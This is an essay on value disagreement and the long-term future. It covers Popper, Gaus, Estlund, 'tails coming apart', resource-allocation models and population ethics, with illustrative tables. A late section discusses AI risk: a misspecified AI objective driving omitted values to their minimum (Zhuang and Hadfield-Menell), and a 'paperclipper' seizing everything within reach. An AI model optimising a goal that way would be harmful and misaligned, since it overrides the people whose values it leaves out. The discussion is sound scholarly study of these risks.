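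The partial ranking leaves out how strongly people feel. Ada's row in the table would look the same whether she thinks X is hugely better than D or hardly better at all. The example shows that people can agree on most comparisons and still disagree about how to rank the best options, but it doesn't show that those disagreements are important.

People may start arguing about ideals before they have solved their shared problems. In poverty (P), all three people agree that a decent society (D), X and Y would each be an improvement. But if the society can move straight from P to any of these, they will disagree about which to choose while they are still poor. Ben wants to end poverty, but he would much rather move to Y than to X, which he ranks below D. Real programmes against poverty may raise the same difficulty. A government can give poor families money to spend as they like, or it can build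 schools and require their children to attend. Either policy may end poverty, but the two may produce people who want different things.

### Gaus on uneven ground

Agreed improvements may not take everyone closer to their own ideal, even for a while. The philosopher Gerald Gaus explained why in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictured possible societies as a landscape in which similar societies lie close together and better ones are higher. If there is only one hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top, but on uneven ground they will reach a nearby peak, which may be much lower than the highest one and in the opposite direction.

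Alexander explains that the picture comes from biology, where Sewall Wright proposed it in 1932 to describe how an organism's fitness depends on its genes. The ground is uneven because genes interact. Policies interact too, so a change that is good in one setting can do harm in another. Popper had noticed part of this difficulty in his 1940 lecture, where he warned that it is hard to tell whether a step leads towards or away from a very distant ideal.

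Gaus also argued that people with different values see different landscapes. Suppose two people, Dora and Emil, each score six possible societies. They live in society 3, and each reform can move them only one place.

| Society | 1 | 2 | 3 (now) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Emil | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Moving to society 2 is a joint improvement that raises Dora's score from 4 to 6 and Emil's from 4 to 7. They stop there because Emil would like to continue to society 1 and Dora would not. The reform has moved Emil one step closer to his ideal, but Dora is now four steps from hers, society 6, instead of three. To get there, she would first have to undo a reform she supported.

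She may have been right to support it. She gains 2 points now, and if the society can easily reverse the reform, she has lost little. But some reforms create institutions and habits that are hard to remove. If this is one of them, she has a reason to oppose it even though it would make the world better by her own standards. The recent idea of a *viatopia* differs from piecemeal reform on this point, because a viatopia is an intermediate state chosen partly because good futures remain within reach of it.

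Alexander uses the landscape to criticise Popper. He argues that small improvements usually end on a minor peak, far below the best society available. He would rather tackle connected problems together, and accept that things may get worse for a time if the expected benefit is large enough. His examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's postwar government in Britain. Both were ambitious and popular, and neither government tried to rebuild the whole of society.

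This is good advice for people who agree about where the high ground is. Dora could use it to justify crossing the low ground at society 4 to reach society 6. But Emil sees no high ground on the other side, and the journey from society 2 would take him from 7 points to 1. As people get better at reaching distant parts of the landscape, they will face such choices more often.

### Estlund's defence of ideals

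Popper, Sen and Gaus each give reasons to manage without an agreed ideal, but the American philosopher David Estlund defended ideals in *Utopophobia* (2020), a book about the fear of setting standards too high. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) argues that a theory of justice can be true even if no society will ever meet its standard. If we adopted a lower standard because people were more likely to meet it, we would be choosing our moral beliefs for their convenience. He compares justice to financial prudence. Someone who saved too little when young may now need to save more than she otherwise would, but she still should have saved enough from the beginning.

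One of his objections to Sen is that we can never use a theory that only compares societies to call one just. "Just" would then be like "heavy". A 100-pound cat is heavy for a cat and a 200-pound car is light for a car, but we can't call either heavy or light without a comparison.

Estlund's other objection is more relevant to how much people can agree about. Only a few comparisons are obvious. To rank the rest, we have to reason from our moral convictions, many of which concern what full justice would be. Estlund thinks we would probably reason worse if we set aside our convictions about full justice, though he does not claim to have shown that we need them.

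If he is right, disagreement about ideals will spread to many of the smaller comparisons. Ada, Ben and Cora would still agree about famine and poverty, the clearest cases, but they might not agree about two versions of D with different tax systems or schools. The set of agreed improvements would then be smaller than it seems if we consider only extreme cases. This isn't inevitable, because people with different ideals may still agree on a tax or a school, as they do on a hospital.

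Estlund also warns against what he calls the *fallacy of approximation*, the assumption that a society must be better if it meets more of the conditions of an ideal one. In an example he takes from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, free speech may be valuable in a society where people also have roughly equal power, but that does not mean it is equally valuable where a few people have most of the power. A society that already fails to meet one condition of the ideal could sometimes do better by departing from another as well. A shared ideal is therefore not enough to ensure that people agree about the next step, and, as Dora and Emil show, it is not necessary either.

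Much of the opposition to ideals comes from twentieth-century history. Berlin observed that people who believe in a final solution that will make everyone happy forever will think any sacrifice is justified, and he thought Lenin and Mao reasoned this way. According to Estlund, Gaus feared that theories of ideal justice could lead to disasters like those of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. Estlund accepts that too much idealism is dangerous but adds that too little is as well. The abolition of slavery, for example, once seemed implausible, and extreme idealists launched it.

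Popper could cite the abolitionists in support of his view, because slavery is a very concrete evil and they did not need a blueprint of the ideal society to oppose it. They are a better example of how far reformers should be willing to go than of why reformers need a complete ideal.

### Evils that only some people recognise

Popper admitted that people disagree even about violence. He wrote that some love it and would find a life without it shallow and trivial. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the point much further by listing features of the present world that different moral perspectives regard as catastrophic.

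| Moral perspective | What it regards as a present catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are in decline |
| Conservative morality | Most people break norms of sexual propriety, marriage and birth rates are falling in most countries, and gambling and drug use are common |
| Pro-life ethics | More than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides |
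| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases, and immigration laws restrict freedom and make the world poorer |
| Environmentalism | Climate change, the destruction of ecosystems and the loss of species |
| Communism and various forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and the alienation of workers |

They mean that, from each of these perspectives, the world has lost a significant part of the value it could have had. They do not mean that people with these perspectives think the world is worse than extinction, or even that it has got worse.

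Only some of these problems could give people a shared goal. Nearly everyone would like to stop children dying of preventable diseases. But if a government banned abortion, abolished capitalism or opened its borders, people would disagree about whether it had ended a catastrophe or started one.

Popper could reply that much of the table fails his test. People who have no religion, or who have sex before marriage, do not usually report this as a misery, and those who call it an evil are relying on an ideal of how people should live. People can turn almost any ideal into a complaint in this way. For example, a scholar can call bliss without knowledge "ignorance", and a hedonist can call study without pleasure "drudgery". Popper could say that he meant his contrast to cover only suffering that the sufferers themselves can report, not everything that somebody might call an evil.

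Some victims cannot report anything. Animals cannot take part in a political discussion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that tens of billions live in misery on farms every year, and that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People disagree about whether a fetus is a victim at all. Even adults do not always recognise that someone is wronging them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that in past societies with slavery, cruel punishments and the subjugation of women, the wrong was often not obvious even to the people who suffered it.

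Reformers who act only on reported suffering will miss evils of this kind. If they try to address these evils too, they lose much of the easy agreement Popper hoped for.

A single dissenter can also greatly shrink Sen's partial ranking. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora are joined by a hermit who believes that wealth corrupts people and whose order is P, D, X, Y, F. The seven agreed comparisons fall to four, all of them about famine. The others could leave him out because his view is unusual and a shared goal, as defined here, needs only the support of nearly every view. Leaving out the perspectives in the table would be harder to justify, because most of them have many followers.

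## Why shared values part under strong optimisation, 2014 to 2025

Dora and Emil agreed about a reform that moved their society one step, but disagreed about where to go next. *Optimisation* means searching for the option that scores highest on some measure and bringing it about, and it is stronger when people can reach more options. Even people whose values mostly agree tend to choose different things when optimisation is strong. How much they lose as a result depends on why their choices differ, and the explanations below imply very different losses.

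### The best by one measure is seldom the best by another

In *Why the tails come apart*, published on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, Lewis (2014) described a pattern that is not specific to morality. Tall men tend to be better at basketball, and the average player in the NBA, the top American league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall. But thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record are very good, but they were not the best players of their time.

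One explanation is that too much of a helpful trait can have drawbacks. Very tall players might be less agile, for instance. Lewis guesses that hidden trade-offs like this are common, but he found the pattern in so many places that he looked for an explanation that didn't depend on them.

Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two traits are unrelated. Ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are 3 above. (A standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people are within one of the average.) The most conscientious of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3 above. Adding the two traits gives 5.5 for the first person and 6 for the second. Although more intelligence always adds to wealth in this example,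 the richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, less intelligent group.

A graph shows the same thing. If each person is a point, with one measure on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical, two correlated measures usually produce a cloud shaped like a tilted ellipse. Because an ellipse has rounded ends, its rightmost point is a little below its highest point. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower and brings the two points closer together, but they meet only if the correlation is perfect.

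Lewis also describes the correlation as an angle between two arrows, one for each measure. Multiplying someone's distance from the average on one measure by the cosine of the angle gives their expected distance on the other. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so someone 4 standard deviations above average on the first measure should be about 2 above on the second. Lewis calls the cosine the R-square, but it is the correlation coefficient, *r*. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, not the half that he states.

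He was mainly interested in choosing charities and careers. The charity that looks best probably isn't the best one, but it's still the best bet because nobody knows which of the others is better. We can apply his idea to disagreements about the future by replacing the estimate and the truth with two people's values.

### A choice among a million projects

Suppose the hedonist and the scholar each score a million possible projects. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two sets is 0.9. If the hedonist and the scholar compared two projects chosen at random, they would prefer the same one about 86 per cent of the time.

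The best of a million projects scores about 4.86 on average. If the hedonist chooses her favourite, we should expect it to score 0.9 times as much on the scholar's scale, or about 4.38. The scholar's own favourite would also have scored about 4.86 on his scale, so he loses about a tenth by letting her choose.

| Number of projects | Average score of a person's favourite | The same project on the other's scale | Chance that both have the same favourite |
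|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 86% |
| 70 | 2.38 | 2.14 | about 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | about 20% |

The first two chances in the last column follow from a formula and simulations in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Gwern also reports a 1960 proof that as the number of options grows, the chance of a shared favourite eventually falls towards what it would be if the two measures were unrelated. The fall is slower than he suggests. At a correlation of 0.9, a shared favourite out of a million options still occurs roughly one time in five, though he calls it "near-impossible" even at 0.95.

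So the two people usually have different favourites, but neither has much reason to mind. Typically, the scholar prefers only about half a dozen of the million projects to the hedonist's choice. They could do better still by choosing a project near the tip of the ellipse, between its rightmost and highest points, which would give each of them a score of about 4.74, or 97.5 per cent of the highest score they could have had.

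The loss stays at a tenth however many projects there are, because the share the second person keeps equals the correlation. The gap in points still grows, from 0.06 with two projects to 0.49 with a million. The scholar would lose half of what he could have had only if the correlation fell to 0.5. These shares are measured from the average project and would be different if the zero point were set elsewhere.

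Strong optimisation can also make people look more opposed than they are. A reader who commented on *Why the tails come apart* pointed out that if we cut off the top right corner of the cloud with a diagonal line, the points in that corner will seem to slope downwards, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Another reader gave the example of the SAT, an American admissions test. Pupils who do well in mathematics also tend to do well in the verbal part, but the two scores can be negatively correlated within a single school, because the school has selected pupils with similar totals. In the same way, if the hedonist and the scholar shortlist the projects with the highest combined scores, the projects one likes more will tend to be those the other likes less. If they argue only about the shortlist, they may forget how much they agreed on when drawing it up.

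Correlated measures do not always diverge at the extremes. A third reader ran simulations with a distribution that produces occasional enormous values, and found that the top option on one measure was much more reliably the top option on the other. Lewis thought this happened because the shared factor varied far more than the noise added to it. Another comment said that stock markets can show the opposite pattern, because different sectors move fairly independently in ordinary times but crash together. Similarly, people with different values might agree about the most extreme cases if one shared concern, such as avoiding extinction, is much more important than everything else.

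### Why the ellipse may be the wrong picture

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) used research on happiness to apply Lewis's idea to moral views. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when they ask how meaningful people find their lives. But everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

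Scott Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear cases. These cases don't determine which measure of happiness the word refers to, so one child may grow up thinking that Finland is happier than Costa Rica and another may think the reverse. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree on 99.9 per cent of such questions and never notice that their concepts differ slightly.

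He thinks moral views work the same way. Nearly everyone agrees that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, and a moral theory seems plausible largely because it fits such judgements. Plausible theories therefore agree about ordinary cases partly because we take theories seriously when they do, and this agreement tells us little about what they imply in other cases. In his deliberately silly examples, utilitarianism taken far enough would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious morality would have us singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and an ethics of rules would make everybody a libertarian.

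At this point he doubts that the ellipse is the right picture. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm. But if someone turned all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue feeling euphoria, a religious person would find this "completely abominable" rather than second-best.

He therefore replaces the ellipse with a map of the trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Someone who had only travelled between the first two stations could not tell which line she was on.

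It is easy to construct a case where near-perfect agreement turns into this kind of opposition. Suppose that the hedonist values a pleasure in proportion to its intensity, *x*. The scholar values it at

*x* − *x*²/20,

because mild pleasures make study easier and intense ones crowd it out.

| Intensity of pleasure | Hedonist | Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
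| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | −40 |

The scholar would rather have no pleasure at all than pleasure at an intensity of 40. But if ordinary life contains only intensities between 0 and 2, the correlation between his scores and the hedonist's is above 0.999. Anyone who extrapolated from these cases would predict that the scholar could let the hedonist choose and lose almost nothing.

This is the kind of hidden trade-off that Lewis set aside. His general explanation, which needs no trade-off, leads to different favourites but only a small loss. One view's ideal can be a disaster for another only if their goals conflict, and ordinary cases may not show whether they do.

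A reader of Scott Alexander's essay objected that grip strength and arm strength are a poor metaphor for moral disagreement, since they at least go together. Another replied that people follow different measures in both cases, and that the cases differ in how closely those measures are related. Two people asked to name the strongest man might choose two different weightlifters, but if one meant muscles and the other meant conscience, they might choose the boxer Mike Tyson and the gentle children's television presenter Fred Rogers. On this account, obeying scripture and maximising pleasure may have little to do with each other in general, and lead to the same choices only in the narrow range of situations people have faced so far.

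The map also has a weakness: every line on it ends somewhere extreme, because it shows what would happen if people followed one principle all the way. Utilitarianism may be like this, since it tells us to maximise a single quantity. But most people have more than one principle, and many care less about each additional unit of any one thing they value. Their ideal future might be a much improved version of ordinary life, and there is no particular reason to expect two such futures to be at opposite extremes.

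### The same conflict inside one person

Having several principles can also be a problem. Scott Alexander compares his to train lines, and says his morality tells him to follow the Red, Green and Yellow Lines all at once. This is easy while they share a track. Once they separate, he has to choose between Richmond on the Red Line and Warm Springs on the Green Line, and feel awful about being so far from the line he didn't take.

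Scott Alexander gives the example of creating people. While it is hard to create or destroy people, a utilitarian can concentrate on making existing lives better. If it became easy, she would have to choose between creating as many happy people as possible and preventing suffering by having no more people at all, and Alexander finds both options awful.

If Scott Alexander is right, the difficulty would remain even if everyone had the same values or one person could decide everything. The other conflicts in the four-step argument differ because they arise between views. His worry also goes further than Berlin's point that every choice between values involves some loss. The person in the earlier example who preferred 8 units of liberty and 2 of equality had an ideal future and could be fairly happy with it, whereas Alexander worries that each available extreme might be so bad by one of his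 principles that he would not want it. But someone in his position could decline both extremes and have an ideal somewhere in between. The worry is more serious if the middle is unavailable or unstable, which Alexander doesn't try to show.

He limits the problem to people who, like him, think that morality depends in some way on what we mean by it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of our concepts can simply do whatever is right. But she still has to find out what that is, and if she relies on intuitions formed in ordinary cases, she will have much the same trouble.

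In the comments, one reader proposed staying in the region where at least several moral systems agree, so that a person whose morality implies she should put the whole population on drugs should probably do something else. Another reader answered that this is a good rule for nearly everyone now alive, since none of us could carry out such a plan anyway, but that it becomes problematic if we imagine somebody who could. Staying where views agree would also require a hedonist to give up the far better future she believes would come from pursuing her own values further, and a scholar to give up his.

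### What people want once their needs are met

The explanations so far take people's values as given and describe what happens when people act on them. Satisfying basic needs may also change what people care about. Our ancestors wanted food, sex and enough success in fights over resources to stay alive. Hungry people aren't fussy about flavours, but once food is plentiful, the drive to seek it persists and people put their effort into distinctions that make no difference to their survival. Competition over resources becomes competition over status, and contraception lets people pursue sexual variety without having children.

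While a need is pressing, nearly everyone pursues the same goal. Once it is met, people keep striving, but what they strive for depends on chance and history. Someone becomes a tennis player, for example, because there was a court near her school. On this account, people acquire more disagreements as more of their needs are met, rather than discovering deep ones they already had.

The same could be true of moral concerns. An impulse not to hurt one's neighbours, which once helped small groups to cooperate, has grown into concern for strangers and, in some people, for animals. Two people may feel almost the same about a chicken, except that one gives its life no weight and the other gives it a thousandth of the weight of a human life. This tiny difference, which might well be an accident of upbringing, leads to very different priorities. Forethought says that factory farms now slaughter over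 70 billion land animals, apparently each year, and to the second person these deaths matter as much as the deaths of 70 million people.

One objection to this account is that the wants people are left with are mostly for status, which is as basic and universal as hunger. Positional goods are hard to provide for everyone, but people don't want them at random. A supporter of the account can reply that tastes in food and sex aren't mostly about status, and that chance still determines whether people seek it through tennis, video games or scientific citations. The critic can answer that these are only different routes to one simple goal. Who is right depends on whether people would switch routes to gain more status. A scientist who would give up research as soon as tennis brought her more admiration mainly values status, while one who would continue in obscurity has acquired a new value by chance.

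A second objection is that different tastes need not conflict. A town can have both Thai and Italian restaurants. Societies have rules about who may eat what when food is scarce, and need them less when there is enough for everybody. The reply is that we cannot draw a clear line between tastes and moral values. People who think killing animals is wrong are not satisfied by a vegetarian restaurant next door to a steakhouse. The objection still reduces the number of disagreements that matter, because most differences in flavour, music or hobbies are like the choice between restaurants.

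A third objection is that human values may not have changed much. People who live by hunting and gathering also want happiness, meaning and the approval of others, so these wants are not products of leisure. Perhaps we evolved them because they helped us survive, and they now guide our plans in a world where survival is easier. This seems plausible, but it doesn't settle what people will do next, because two people can both want a meaningful life and find meaning in quite different things.

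Even if all this is true, people may still care strongly about values they acquired by accident. Most people love their native language because of where they were born, and they would still be sorry to see it disappear.

### When two lists of priorities run out of common items

Even if nobody's values changed and people had no trouble applying them to unfamiliar cases, prosperity could make their disagreements matter more, because they might run out of shared goods to spend their resources on.

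Forethought reaches its "fork in the road" by imagining a list of improvements for each of two views, in order of priority. Both lists begin with easily cured diseases and then move on to extreme poverty, but eventually they share no more items. The next item on one view's list then leads towards a future close to that view's ideal and rules out a future close to the other's.

Stronger optimisation makes people with different values disagree sooner because it lets them aim at more specific things. With limited power, someone who wants pleasure and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied will both improve health. With much more power, the first might design lives of uniform bliss in which people have hardly any preferences. As each improves the lives they favour, those lives become less like the ones the other wants, and may even become worse by the other's standards.

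A simple model shows how large the resulting loss could be. Each view values a world at

10(1 − e⁻ᵍ) + *x*,

where *g* is the amount of resources spent on a shared good, such as health, and *x* is the amount spent on something that only this view cares about. The first unit spent on health is worth 6.3 points, the second 2.3 and the third 0.9, and no amount of health is ever worth more than 10 points in total. A unit of a view's own good is always worth exactly 1 point.

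Whoever is in charge should therefore start with health and stop when a little more of it adds less than 1 point per unit. This happens at about 2.3 units, when health has provided 9 of its possible 10 points. Up to then, it makes no difference which view the person in charge holds. Every later unit goes to the good favoured by that person's view, which is worthless according to the other view.

| Total resources | Value to the view in charge | Value to the other view | Share of the other view's own best |
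|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 5 | 11.7 | 9 | 77% |
| 11.3 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 9 | 34% |
| 100 | 106.7 | 9 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1,006.7 | 9 | 0.9% |

The other view gets 9 points in every row. If the hedonist is in charge, the scholar is no worse off with total resources of 100 than with 5, and everyone is healthy in both worlds. But the amount he could have had if the resources had gone to his own good grows with the total. He has no complaint if he cares only about whether things get worse, but if he compares the future with what it could have been, he loses 92 per cent of that.

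Shared goods also take up a smaller part of the budget as it grows, falling from 46 per cent when the total is 5 units to 2.3 per cent when it is 100. Someone who saw only how the first 5 units were spent might reasonably conclude that people with the two views wanted nearly the same things.

### What the model assumes

These results depend on assumptions that are easy to change. Perhaps the most important is that an extra unit of a view's own good is never worth less than the one before. This makes both views *linear*, meaning that in the long run twice the resources give about twice the value. A *satiable* view reaches nearly its maximum value with limited resources. If each view's own good could never be worth more than 10 points, the other view would still get at least about half of its maximum value, however rich the world became. If the limit were 2 points, it would get more than 80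 per cent.

A larger shared good delays the conflict. Suppose that health is worth up to 1,000 points instead of 10. People acting on the view in charge would then spend 6.9 units on it. With total resources of 100, this would achieve 91 per cent of the best outcome possible by the other view's standards, instead of 8 per cent. That share would not fall to half until resources reached about 1,006. Two people with these values would still come into conflict eventually, but they could cooperate for a very long time before it mattered much.

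The model also assumes that the scholar and the hedonist each see no value in the other's good. If the scholar thinks a unit of bliss is worth half as much as a unit of study, he keeps 54 per cent of his best possible score when the hedonist has 100 units to spend, and never less than half. This resembles the correlation example, where the share he kept depended on how closely the two scores were related. But if he slightly dislikes bliss, losing a tenth of a point per unit, the 97.7 units of bliss lower his score by 9.8 points. That is more than he gained from health, so by his standards it would have been better to spend nothing. With stronger dislike, the model produces the abominable outcomes that made Scott Alexander give up the ellipse.

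Another assumption is that each unit of resources serves only one purpose. Forethought notes that some uses, which it calls *hybrid goods*, may serve two views at once. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom might create a society whose people are both very happy and very wise. If each unit spent this way gave each view 0.9 of a point, neither view would lose more than a tenth of its best outcome. Forethought doubts that linear views will often find such goods, because the most efficient way to produce bliss and the most efficient way to produce wisdom are probably both very specific. The case for a heavy loss relies on this guess about what future technology will allow.

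The model also assumes that one view controls everything, which makes the loss as large as it can be unless one view actively dislikes what the other values. If the two views instead divided the resources left after health, each would achieve 54 per cent of its best outcome when total resources are 100.

It is harder to say whether real people have linear values. Forethought expects that as people become richer, more resources will go to the wants that fade most slowly, and many personal wants fade quickly. But it warns that the remaining wants may be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or collect galaxies as others collect coins. These wants would produce the same conflict as rival moral ideals, since a galaxy in one person's collection can't be used to realise someone else's ideal.

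Today's billionaires offer a little evidence about what people do when they can afford nearly everything they need. Forethought estimates their combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. It estimates their charitable giving at about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. This suggests that great wealth doesn't automatically lead people to spend most of it on others. But we can't infer from it how they would use a million times as much, and a billionaire who leaves her money invested may not have decided yet what to do with it.

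## How much one view loses when another is optimised, 2009 to 2025

In the model of health, bliss and study, the scholar can lose almost everything when the future is optimised for the hedonist, because the hedonist places no value on study. Most people's values overlap far more, but a well-known argument about artificial intelligence implies that the future might still be worth very little if those who shape it care about everything that matters except one thing.

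### A future with one thing missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, made this argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagined removing one human value at a time. A civilisation that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines like Nozick's. One that didn't care about consciousness might create something that looked like flourishing but that nobody experienced. Yudkowsky thought several such omissions, though not all, would be this damaging.

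The AI researcher Katja Grace replied that these omissions are rather special. Faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but software that has learned from photographs to generate faces almost never leaves out the nose. How fragile value is in practice depends on which mistakes are likely as well as how bad the worst small mistake would be.

People can have this special kind of disagreement. Some hedonists sincerely see nothing wrong with endless repetition or life in an experience machine. To them, two of Yudkowsky's three bad futures might be close to ideal.

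### What a goal leaves out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a related theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They were writing about the goals that people give to machines. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and her utility

*U*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s_L*)

rises with each of them. She gives an AI system a goal that also rises with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than *L*. All the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall.

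If the AI pursues this goal to the limit and the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase one that the goal includes. The AI would therefore not have reached the limit.

For example, suppose a city has 30 units each of housing, schools and parks, and an AI planner's goal gives equal weight to housing and schools and none to parks. The planner replaces the parks with 15 more units each of housing and schools. If the residents' utility is the three amounts multiplied together, it falls from 27,000 to 0. If it is the sum of their square roots, it falls from 16.4 to 13.4, a loss of 18 per cent. The theorem implies that the parks disappear, but the residents' loss depends on how well more housing and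 schools can make up for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which utility falls without limit. Roughly, losing an attribute must be so bad that no feasible amount of the others can compensate.

The result doesn't hold if parks help children learn, if the goal is satisfied once there is enough housing, or if the planner stops early. A person can also protect what she forgot to include by correcting the goal as she sees the results.

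If we replace the AI with the hedonist and the forgetful person with the scholar, the same proof applies, and study falls to its minimum. But correction no longer works in the same way, because the person who forgot the parks will want to add them to the list, whereas the hedonist hasn't forgotten anything she cares about.

On the other hand, she may care a little about study. Suppose she divides 100 units of resources between bliss, *b*, and study, *s*, to maximise

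√*b* + 0.1√*s*.

She then gives about 1 unit to study. If the scholar values a world at √*s*, her small concern for study gets him about 1 point out of a possible 10. If she instead maximises *b* + 0.1*s*, she gives study nothing, because every unit does more good by her standards when she spends it on bliss. Whether a weak shared value survives strong optimisation can therefore depend on whether returns diminish.

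### Are other people dangerous too?

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why this reasoning should apply only to machines. Writers on AI risk often use the example of a "paperclipper", an AI that turns everything within its reach into paperclips. If a slight difference in values makes a powerful agent disastrous, perhaps most humans are paperclippers relative to one another.

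Carlsmith gives examples of people who seem to agree about nearly everything. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often read the same blogs, but with enough power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. Even two classical utilitarians could define the best pleasure slightly differently and each regard the other's universe as a waste.

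Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that none of us should trust anyone else with the future. It may even imply that we shouldn't trust ourselves next year, since a book or a love affair could change our values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans would do far better than paperclips, and that much of the danger depends on a single agent having power over everything, which nobody has had so far in the time people have lived together.

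One reader objected that the argument also implies that ordinary population growth is bad for each of us, since it adds people whose values differ from ours. Yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion. Larger populations invent and trade more, so each person may control more resources even as their share of the total shrinks.

Suppose ten people share 100 units equally. The population doubles and output rises to 400, so each person now has 20 units instead of 10. But if either population would eventually reach the same limit of 1,000 units, each person would end up with 50 units in the larger population and 100 in the smaller. Growth then makes the original ten better off at first and worse off later, unless 50 units are enough to satisfy them. The objection therefore shows that other people's power isn't generally a threat under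 ordinary conditions, but not that this remains true once people have reached the limit and everything depends on how they divide it.

Other readers questioned whether people's values differ in the way Carlsmith fears. If everyone wanted only good food for themselves, satisfying one person's values would do nothing for anyone else's, but they would all happily build a machine that fed everybody. A person may also want others to get what *they* want. If the hedonist cares about the scholar in this way, she will make room for study even though she sees no value in it. This protects him only if her concern for him survives her rise to power and outweighs the bliss she would have to give up.

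Another suggestion was that people use moral theories mainly to justify shared instincts. If so, someone who gained great power might change her theory to fit her instincts. This is plausible for people who have never acted on their theories, but it is a guess about a situation nobody has been in.

### Measuring the value of a future

Carlsmith asked how much one person would lose if another person's values were optimised. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much achievable value a future would miss if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. They conclude that, on most plausible views, nearly all such futures would fall far short.

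Moorhouse and MacAskill define a *best feasible future* as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and give it a value of 1. Extinction again has a value of 0, and they set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles between these two outcomes. For instance, a future is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future worth at least 0.9 a *eutopia*, or near-best future. They add that thinking a gamble better doesn't commit anyone to taking it, because it may be wrong to take such risks on other people's behalf.

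Their main test case is *common-sense utopia*, a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They choose among many cultures, science advances safely, and bargaining has replaced war. The Earth is a natural paradise, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital beings.

In the summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's forum name) compare common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours common-sense utopia, which would make it worth more than 0.1 of the best possible future, but they believe this intuition is mistaken.

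### What could be wrong with common-sense utopia

One possible flaw is the size of the population. Population ethics is the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. On the *total view*, a world's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A *critical-level view* adds up only how far each person's wellbeing is above or below some positive level. *Variable-value views* combine total and average wellbeing, for example by multiplying the average by a number that grows ever more slowly as the population rises.

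Suppose a civilisation could use the same resources to support either common-sense utopia or a far more crowded world. The figures are illustrative, and population and totals are in billions.

| | Common-sense utopia | Crowded world |
|---|---|---|
| People, *n* | 100 | 10,000 |
| Wellbeing per person | 100 | 5 |
| Total view | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Critical-level view, level 10 | 9,000 | −50,000 |
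| Variable-value view, average × *n*/(1 + *n*/100) | 5,000 | 495 |

On the total view, common-sense utopia has a fifth of the value of the crowded world. On the critical-level view, the crowded world is much worse than an empty one, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. A compromise isn't easy to find in theory either, because philosophers have proved that several principles of population ethics that each seem obvious can't all be satisfied at once.

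People living in a common-sense utopia would probably not notice the problem. If adding people doesn't make anyone already alive better off, few will campaign for it. The loss under the total view differs from Popper's concrete evils because the people who lose out never exist and so cannot complain.

Digital beings raise similar difficulties. If people own digital beings as they now own software, those beings may be much worse off than they could have been. On some views, owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its work. If death is bad in itself, shutting down huge numbers of digital beings could be a catastrophe. Giving them full rights, including votes, would avoid some of these problems. But they could then multiply quickly until they controlled most of society, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might regard nearly everything worthwhile as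 lost.

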